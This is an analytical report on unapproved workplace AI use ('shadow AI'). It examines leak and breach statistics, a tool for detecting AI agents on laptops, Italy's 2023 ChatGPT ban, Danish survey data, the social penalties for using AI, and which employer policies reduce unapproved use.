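The average organization in Netskope's data had 223 incidents a month of someone sending sensitive data to an AI app against company policy, about twice as many as a year earlier. About 3% of AI users were responsible, and some of them may have been using company accounts. The top quarter of organizations had 2,100 incidents a month, involving 13% of AI users. These companies could be the most careless or have the most thorough rules. Half of all the organizations had no enforceable data policy for AI apps, so nothing their staff pasted into one would have been counted as an incident.

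Prompts in the average organization grew from 3,000 to 18,000 a month, much faster than incidents, so the number of incidents per prompt fell by about two thirds. Netskope suspects that many leaks went undetected because half of its customers lack the rules needed to catch them. Undetected leaks surely make the total too low, but they explain the falling rate only if detection got worse or if use grew fastest at companies without rules. The rate may also have fallen because people who took up AI later ask it more harmless questions, or because employees now send ten short prompts where they used to send two.

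Source code accounted for 42% of the incidents, regulated data such as health and financial records for 32%, and intellectual property for 16%. Verizon also found that source code was the most common data type in 858,440 data loss prevention (DLP) events involving AI tools, ahead of images and structured data. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of policy violations.

Code's share is high partly because programmers use AI a great deal. Software may also recognize code more easily than a confidential strategy memo, because code has a distinctive form. LayerX argues the opposite, that code rarely triggers ordinary keyword rules. If so, its true share would be even higher.

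Shadow AI is also the third most common non-malicious insider act in Verizon's DLP data, with four times the share it had the year before. Some of that increase is surely real, since many more people use AI. But many security teams were also adding AI sites to their rules in 2025, so their tools may have recorded uploads that they would have missed in 2024.

Netskope also reports that 90% of organizations block at least some AI apps, and that the average organization has ten blocks in active use. Forty-five percent block ZeroGPT, which checks whether a text was written by AI, and 43% block DeepSeek. Netskope considers such blocks very effective, because the number of AI apps it tracks grew fivefold while the number in use at the average organization rose only from six to eight. However, most of the 1,600 apps on its list are obscure, and few employees would have tried them even without blocks.

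### One in five breached organizations, then 43%

A DLP event shows that data left the company, but not whether any harm followed. The most quoted evidence on harm is IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people for the report at 600 organizations that had a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM, which sells security and AI governance products, paid for the study and did the analysis.

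One in five of these organizations reported a breach involving shadow AI, and another 11% weren't sure. Only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI, and about a third of those, or 13% of the whole sample, ran regular audits for unapproved AI. Many of the 69% that reported no such breach had therefore probably never looked for one.

The 20% is a share of organizations that had already had a breach, so it does not mean that one company in five has been breached through shadow AI. It is also unclear how closely shadow AI was tied to the breaches studied. The question printed with the result was whether the organization had "experienced a security incident involving shadow AI", and that incident could be separate from the breach whose costs Ponemon recorded. Elsewhere, IBM treats the answers as a share of breaches.

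For the 2026 edition, Ponemon studied breaches at 602 organizations between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that the share with a shadow AI incident rose to 43% and the share with an AI policy fell to 32%. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, up from $4.63 million.

One likely reason for the jump from 20% to 43% is more unapproved use. Another is that the term "shadow AI" had become familiar, so a security manager who would have called something a "careless upload" in 2024 might call it shadow AI in 2026. IBM also recruits a new sample each year, matched to the last one by characteristics such as industry and size, so the two percentages describe different companies. Neither has a margin of error, because the samples are not random.

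The cost of breaches overall also rose, by 12% to $4.99 million per breach, so only part of the increase for shadow AI breaches is specific to shadow AI. More than one in five organizations with a shadow AI incident paid a regulatory fine, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary. That is less than the 32% of all breaches that led to a fine in the 2025 study.

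#### A broader and a narrower meaning of "breach"

Verizon's 2026 breach report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Most cases of employees pasting documents into AI tools would fall under staff errors, which account for 8% of the breaches, or misuse of access, which accounts for 3%. An attack like the one on Vercel would fall under system intrusion, which accounts for 61%, but that category also includes thousands of attacks unrelated to AI tools.

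The gap between 43% and a possible 11% exists partly because Verizon and IBM define a breach differently. Verizon counts a breach only if somebody has confirmed that data reached an unauthorized party. IBM also includes events in which records are "potentially put at risk". An employee who uploads a list of 5,000 customers to a personal chatbot account has put those records at risk even if nobody reads them. Uploading a single contract would not count, because IBM's study left out breaches of fewer than 2,960 records.

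### Why $670,000 is not the cost of shadow AI

In the 2025 study, the average breach cost $4.74 million at organizations with high levels of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with little or none. IBM describes the $670,000 difference as an amount that shadow AI "added" to the cost of a breach.

This compares two groups of organizations, whatever caused their breaches. The average for everybody was $4.44 million. If every organization belonged to one of the two groups, the share in the high group was:

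(4.44 − 4.07) / (4.74 − 4.07) = 0.55

About 55% of the organizations had high levels of shadow AI, but only 20% reported an incident involving it. Most of those with high levels must therefore have had breaches with no known connection to shadow AI, and the $4.74 million figure includes the costs of those breaches too.

IBM also reports that breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $4.63 million, about $200,000 more than the average for all breaches. This smaller figure is closer to what most readers want to know. The same calculation for 2026 gives a difference of $400,000.

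Either difference could have causes other than shadow AI. One is country, because a breach in the United States cost $10.22 million on average, while the average elsewhere works out at about $3.73 million. The sample had about 66 American organizations. If American companies took up AI earlier, 52 of them could plausibly have been in the high group and 14 in the low group. That split would make the high group's average about $690,000 higher even if shadow AI had no effect on costs.

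A shortage of security staff could have a similar effect. Organizations with a serious shortage paid $1.57 million more per breach than the others. An understaffed security team is slow to contain a breach and has little time to review AI tools or look for unapproved ones.

The causation could also run partly in the other direction. An expensive breach often leads to a long investigation. Investigators who spend months going through the logs are more likely to discover that employees were using personal chatbots, which a company with a less expensive breach may never find out.

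Shadow AI may still be harmful. In IBM's study, customer data was compromised in 65% of shadow AI breaches, compared with 53% of all breaches, and shadow AI breaches took about six days longer to find and contain. Both differences would tend to raise costs. IBM acknowledges that variables left out of the study might explain some of its results. Comparing organizations of similar size in the same country and industry would control for some of these variables, but the study's 600 organizations are spread over 16 countries and regions and 17 industries, so each comparison would include very few.

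### Finding an agent on a laptop

The network figures mostly cover chatbots that people open in a browser. Agents are harder to count. Canale and Soulis tested how well a program running on a laptop can find them.

AI agents are hard to detect by their behavior because ordinary programs, such as a developer's package installer, also connect to remote services and run commands. For any agent, one could write what Canale and Soulis call a behavioral twin, the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. A rule that considers only which processes start and what connections they open gets the same information from both programs, so it must either flag both, raising a false alarm on the twin, or flag neither and miss the agent.

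To tell them apart, the detector has to identify who is at the other end of the connection. Canale and Soulis's program, Agent Detector, compares connections with a catalog of 184 entries for AI services. It also looks for 39 known tools and for settings that agents leave behind, and it checks Windows' record of which programs have run. It doesn't read the content of files or prompts. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything.

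A test of Agent Detector used 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, and was repeated five times on one workstation. Two simple behavior-based rules flagged every harmless workload that behaved like an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of these, and it detected every agent in most runs.

The program had more trouble with timing. A connection shows only a numerical address, and many AI providers use delivery networks that share their addresses with unrelated websites. The program therefore relies on Windows' list of recently looked-up names, which might show that an address belonged to api.openai.com a moment ago. Windows discards these entries after one to five minutes. If a connection outlasts its entry, the program can no longer identify the service it leads to.

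Agents that work in bursts are also easy to miss. A scan takes about 0.15 seconds and detects only what is visible at that moment, but these agents may spend most of their time waiting. In the test, about one scan in three detected such an agent.

Detection may be better in practice, because the program runs every hour. If each scan independently has a one-in-three chance of finding the agent, the chance that eight in a row miss it is about 4%. An agent that runs all day would therefore almost certainly be found by the evening. Scans would often miss an agent that runs for ten minutes a day, since on five days out of six no hourly scan would fall within those ten minutes. An agent that a scheduler starts at five past every hour might never be running during a scan.

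The test's 45 trials (nine harmless workloads, each run five times) are too few to show how many false alarms a company would get. A company that scanned 10,000 laptops every hour would make 80,000 scans in an eight-hour day. With an error rate of one in 10,000, which is too low for 45 trials to measure, about eight employees a day would get a notice about an agent they don't have. The program also can't tell whether an agent is approved, so somebody has to keep a list of approved agents.

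No one has yet published a count of unapproved agents across ordinary workplaces comparable to Netskope's figures for chatbots. The test shows that such a count is possible, but it would be too low because it would miss agents that run only briefly or occasionally.

### Why logs and surveys disagree

Surveys suggest that between a quarter and half of office workers have knowingly used unapproved AI. The estimate from Netskope's data is 7% of users in a month, and both figures could be correct for the same workplace.

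In a hypothetical company with 1,000 office workers, 300 have used AI against the rules in the past year. Half of them did so only on their own phones. The other 150 used a work laptop, and 60 of them do so in a typical month. Another 20 employees use personal accounts every month with their manager's permission. If everyone answered honestly, a survey covering the year would find that 30% had broken the rules. The company's logs for a typical month would show 80 people, or 8%, on personal accounts, including the 20 who had permission.

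The errors can also go the other way, because logs include employees who don't know they are breaking a rule. KPMG's survey suggests this group could be large.

Logs and surveys can also show different trends. If the company now blocks personal accounts on its laptops and most of the 60 switch to their phones, the use recorded in the logs will fall sharply, but the use reported in next year's survey may not change.

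Logs are therefore most reliable for studying activity on company equipment, such as which AI services staff visit or whether people with a company login still use a personal one. They are a poor guide to the total amount of unapproved use, especially just after a company has tightened its controls. At little cost, a company could survey staff anonymously before and after the change, asking how often they had used AI for work on a personal device in the past week, and compare the answers with the logs for the same weeks.

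## What happened when AI access was banned, approved or encouraged

To measure a policy's effect, researchers need to know how the same people, or very similar ones, would have behaved without it. Company logs and one-off surveys rarely show that. An unplanned comparison became possible in 2023, when Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks while its neighbors kept it.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

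On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for the way OpenAI collected personal data to train its models. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 software developers in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. If output changed only in Italy, the ban is the likely cause, as long as output in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

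On the first two working days of the ban, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organization on their profile became about half as likely to publish a release, a finished version of a program that others can install. The difference was not significant over the next three working days.

The paper's abstract describes this as a 50% fall in output, which overstates the result. Three broader measures of the same developers' activity showed no significant change, and no measure changed significantly for developers who listed no organization. Releases are also rare. About 960 of the Italian developers listed an organization, and on a normal day 2.4% of such developers published a release. At that rate, they would publish about 46 releases in two days, and the ban would have prevented about 23 of them.

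People appeared to be getting around the ban. On the first working day, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index. Use of the less detectable entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week, though ordinary Tor use hardly changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers lost a couple of days finding a way back to ChatGPT and then worked as before. But the searches came from all over Italy, and nothing links them to the developers in the study.

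A year later the two economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which did not reproduce its main result. They covered more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison group and used broader measures of output. They found no overall effect on the amount of output. Less experienced developers, meaning those who had joined GitHub since 2017, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced developers resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

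One explanation is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions at the time and beginners were slow to notice. It may also have distracted them. The more important result for anyone interested in bans is that most developers' output stayed the same. They may have managed well without ChatGPT, perhaps by using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that remained available, or they may have returned to ChatGPT within hours.

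A national ban is also an imperfect guide to a company's. Employees can get around an office block by using their phones, whereas Italy's block applied at home as well as at work. But a company ban can also be harder to evade, because many companies forbid VPNs on their devices and can punish staff who break the rules. Italy's authority was investigating OpenAI, not its users. The Italian ban was also too short to change many habits. Employers who ban chatbots mostly want to protect confidential data, but the study measured code, so it can't show whether the ban prevented any leaks.

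### Danish workplaces with different rules

Employers in Denmark have taken very different approaches to AI, even for people doing the same job. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed workers in 11 occupations for which chatbots are especially useful, including software development, law, marketing and teaching. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers, chosen from official registers, through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. About 25,000 replied in late 2024. Unlike the commercial surveys of shadow AI, this one used a probability sample, although nearly four in five people didn't answer.

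About 43% of the workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, 21% said it allowed them to, and 6% said it prohibited them. Where employers encouraged it, 83% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 21% did so daily. Without encouragement, 47% had used one and 8% did so daily. These estimates compare workers of similar age, experience and occupation.

Among people whose employer banned chatbots, the share who had used one was roughly a third of the baseline rate, or about 16% if the baseline is the 47%. Unlike KPMG's figures on bans, the Danish figures include people who don't use AI, and they suggest that far fewer people use chatbots when their employer forbids it.

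The true effect of a ban could be larger or smaller than this. The 16% includes anyone who tried ChatGPT once in early 2023, before their employer banned it. Some workers may not admit to breaking a rule, even to a statistics office. Employers may also be more likely to ban chatbots where staff have little use for them.

If 6% of workers are under a ban and 16% of those have used a chatbot anyway, then about 1% of all workers have used one despite a ban. Any shadow AI beyond that must occur at workplaces that allow chatbots or have no clear rule, so bans can't explain it.

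Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a later version of the study, separate the things an employer can do to promote AI:

| What the employer does | Workers who have used a chatbot for work |
|---|---|
| None of the measures below | 41% |
| Provides a company chatbot | 57% |
| Provides training | 69% |
| Encourages use | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

AI use is higher among employees who are only encouraged to use it than among those who are only given a company chatbot, although encouragement costs almost nothing. Humlum and Vestergaard call this comparison descriptive. It doesn't prove that encouragement causes people to take up AI, since managers may encourage something their staff already do.

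The survey counted use of any chatbot, whether or not the employer had approved it, so none of these percentages measures unapproved use. An employee who uses ChatGPT with the employer's encouragement may be following the rules, and 39% of the employers who encouraged chatbots had none of their own.

For the same reason, the survey can't show whether a company chatbot replaces personal accounts. Out of every 100 workers, 41 have used a chatbot at an employer that does nothing, compared with 57 at a similar employer that provides one. All 57 may use the company's chatbot and have given up their own accounts, or 41 may still use their own accounts while only the other 16 use the company's. The survey could have distinguished between these possibilities by asking which account people had used last.

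The survey gives an idea of how much time an employee loses by obeying a ban. Chatbot users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working time, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. The figure was 6.8%, or two and a half hours, for marketing staff whose employers encouraged chatbots, and 0.6%, or 13 minutes, for teachers at schools that didn't encourage them. If speed is the main motive for shadow AI, a ban should be much harder to enforce in a marketing department than in a school.

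### What colleagues think of people who use AI

Some employees hide their AI use because they expect colleagues to think less of them. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, with 4,439 participants, that tested whether this expectation is accurate. People expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did see AI users that way.

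*Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that people judged AI users more harshly than those who had asked a colleague or used other software, so the penalty isn't simply for needing help. An earlier poster on the research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes a hiring task in which participants had an incentive to choose well. Those who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did. If that holds in real workplaces, the penalty should shrink as more managers start using AI.

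In an experiment by Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), described in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, reviewers assessed identical code. They rated an engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the engineer had used AI to write the code, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that colleagues become less willing to help someone who works with AI.

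*GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) examined what employees gain by not disclosing their AI use. At a large consulting firm, 92 managers rated research briefs of the kind their analysts write to win clients. Two junior analysts had written each brief without AI and then revised it with ChatGPT.

When the researchers didn't disclose which briefs involved ChatGPT, the managers couldn't tell. 78% believed that the analysts had used it for the revised briefs, and 73% believed the same of the originals. They also rated the revised briefs about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale, though the analysts had spent more hours on those. When the researchers did disclose ChatGPT's use, managers undervalued the analysts' contribution to the briefs that involved it. Analysts at this firm therefore stood to benefit most from using ChatGPT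 without disclosing it. Avoiding it brought them little credit, since 44% of managers still thought AI had helped with the originals after being told it hadn't.

Yang and colleagues call undisclosed AI use "shadow adoption", even when the tool is approved. The penalty for disclosing AI use also affects the approved route, because asking for permission means telling somebody, often a manager, that one wants AI to do part of the job. A company could cut its review from six weeks to a day and still receive few requests if employees think asking makes them look lazy.

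These experiments mostly measure quick judgments about strangers. A manager who has worked with someone for five years has better evidence of that person's competence than whether they used a chatbot.

### How people respond to an AI rule

In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how freelancers respond to their clients' rules on AI use. They collected AI policies from clients and had 100 freelancers read five each, ranging from no AI at all to full automation. The freelancers explained what each policy allowed and what they would do.

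The freelancers intended to follow each policy but often misunderstood it. They read strict policies too loosely and permissive ones too strictly. They most overestimated what was allowed when a policy permitted AI for "minor tasks". Freelancers considered drafting an email minor, while clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer. Some clients' "no AI" policies went on to allow AI for certain tasks.

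Interviews in the same study suggest that people also infer permission that nobody meant to give. One freelancer said that if a client wanted 500 spreadsheet tasks by the following Wednesday, "that's a clear green light for AI". An employee whose manager sets an impossible deadline could easily reason the same way.

These results are good evidence that unclear rules cause some unapproved use. They also fit the prediction that clearer rules would increase approved use, because freelancers were avoiding AI where clients would have been happy for them to use it. Freelancers who had already seen explicit AI policies interpreted new ones more accurately, so practice seems to help.

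Hwang and colleagues found that clients who banned AI expected freelancers who used it anyway to tell them, but freelancers often saw the ban as a reason to stay silent, since admitting AI use would confirm that they had broken the rule. An employer that bans AI may therefore learn of a leak later than one that allows it. However, the study measured what freelancers said they would do, and freelancers differ from employees in having no IT department and usually no long-term contract.

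*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) recorded actual behavior, though it was designed to study something else. It gave some participants an AI assistant for a task and had others work without one. The researchers told everyone twice not to use outside help and saved a copy of each answer every minute. In the group without the assistant, 6% of participants showed direct signs of AI use, such as emojis or pieces of a chatbot conversation. Another 7% had left the page and had suspiciously sudden jumps in word count.

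About one participant in eight seems to have broken a clear written rule during a single task. The true share could be higher, because someone who slowly retyped an answer from a phone might have escaped notice, or lower, because some people may have pasted in a draft they had written elsewhere. An employee faces the same choice several times a week, so the share who break a similar rule at least once in a year is probably much larger.

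Bans may also put women at a disadvantage by stopping mainly the people who follow rules. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2024 experiment by Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson, who presented Norwegian students with hypothetical courses that either allowed or banned ChatGPT. Male students were more likely to say they would keep using it under a ban. The Danish survey shows a similar pattern. At workplaces that prohibited chatbots, use was only a third as common, but about 80% of the usual gap between men and women remained. The gap there was nearly 10 percentage points, although only about 16% of workers had used a chatbot.

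There is little experimental evidence so far on whether a bad approved tool drives people to an unapproved one. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 340 employees for *Corporate AI Inadequacy and Employee Shadow Generative AI Usage*. Those with inadequate company tools were more frustrated but less afraid of falling behind in adopting AI, and the two feelings had different links with unapproved use. They may have been less afraid because nobody at their company seemed to be ahead. If so, a poor approved tool both pushes people toward shadow AI and removes one reason for using it. A survey taken at one time can't establish that the tools caused either feeling.

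Employees may also break AI rules to help their employer. *Effects of Task Type and Organization Identification on Shadow AI Usage* (Huang, 2026) describes a planned experiment on whether people who identify strongly with their employer do this, and whether they then feel proud, guilty or both.

### From company bans to company chatbots

Many employers first responded to ChatGPT by restricting it. Samsung and the US bank JPMorgan both blocked it in 2023, and *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) describes both bans as examples from the past. Employers in Denmark also turned away from restrictions. Denmark's largest bank, Danske Bank, launched its own chatbot, DanskeGPT, in March 2024. By the end of that year, outright bans had become rare in the 11 occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard studied, though some remained in jobs that involve sensitive data, such as financial advice, or demand great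 accuracy, such as law. Some employers elsewhere have gone much further, including the e-commerce company Shopify, which now treats AI use as a basic expectation of its staff.

A bank may have lifted its ban because it negotiated a contract that protects its data, so the end of a ban doesn't show that staff had been ignoring it, as in Samsung's case.

The two rounds of the Danish survey allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The share of workers who had used ChatGPT for work rose from 40% in late 2023 to 49% in late 2024, and most of the employers' initiatives began between the two surveys. Humlum and Vestergaard think these initiatives may explain much of the change, including a smaller gap between men and women. But ChatGPT also improved and became more familiar that year, and the share of people who have ever used a tool tends to rise whatever employers do.

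A better test would compare counts of unapproved use at a company before and after it approved a tool or sped up its approvals. Samsung's case has the dates but no counts of unapproved use, and Netskope's figures combine all its customers, so they can't show the effect of any one company's decision.

### Which policies reduce unapproved use?

**Written bans** probably reduce AI use substantially without ending it. The Danish comparison suggests a reduction of about two thirds, and most participants in the productivity experiment appear to have obeyed a rule that was easy to break. Bello and Hastings's model, in which a written ban has no effect, therefore probably underestimates bans. But some of the Danish employers may have blocked chatbots as well as forbidding them, in which case the written rule caused only part of the reduction.

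Bans are likely to be hardest to enforce on the people who gain most from AI. Some of the blind and low-vision software professionals whom Cha and colleagues interviewed secretly used AI at companies that had banned it, because they didn't want to lose the productivity they gained. One participant with some responsibility for other employees had "turned a blind eye" to such use a few times. This supports a weaker version of the claim about slow approved routes, that a ban can work for most staff but still fail for those who work much more slowly without AI.

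The finer details of a policy may matter less than whether it permits AI. *Chat First, Worry Later*, a study of people's privacy concerns when using ChatGPT at work, found hardly any difference in use between types of policy. People whose employers restricted how they could use ChatGPT reported slightly more kinds of use, though this result was only marginally significant. Policies did somewhat improve people's knowledge of what happens to their data.

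**Technical blocks** have the least certain effect on total use. Italy's experience suggests that some people start looking for a way around a block on the first day, but it doesn't show how many succeed. A company's block is also easier to get around than a country's. A block could still reduce leaks considerably. Suppose 100 employees paste documents into chatbots each month, and after a block 40 switch to their phones and 60 stop. Leaks would fall by more than half, and probably further, since few people will retype a 30-page contract on a phone. But the employer could no longer see what the remaining 40 were doing, and some of them might choose a less secure chatbot than the one it blocked. Employers most need to know how many people would switch and how many would stop, but none of these studies measured that.

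**Substitution** has more evidence, though none is conclusive. At Netskope's customers, about five in six people with a company account didn't use a personal one on monitored equipment. In Denmark, workers whose employer provided a chatbot were more likely to use AI at all. An approved tool may therefore move existing use to a safer account but also create new users, some of whom will later open their own accounts. Encouragement and training were associated with even more use than having a company chatbot was, so buying licenses and barely mentioning them is unlikely to have much effect.

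A randomized trial could measure directly whether workers use personal AI accounts less when their company offers them an AI tool. In a 2025 study cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, Dillon and colleagues offered Microsoft Copilot to randomly chosen workers and found that take-up depended heavily on which firm they worked for. A similar trial could compare visits to personal AI accounts, at least on company equipment, between workers who got the offer and those who didn't.

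**Faster approval** is untested in these studies, none of which varied how long employees waited. The evidence for it comes from the older interviews about IT security and from managers' accounts of what their staff do. A large company could test it cheaply by promising a randomly chosen half of its departments an answer within two days and leaving the rest with the usual wait. If slowness is the problem, the departments with faster answers should submit more requests and use fewer unapproved tools. If they submit no more requests than before, it is more likely that employees don't know the procedure exists or don't want anyone to know they use AI.
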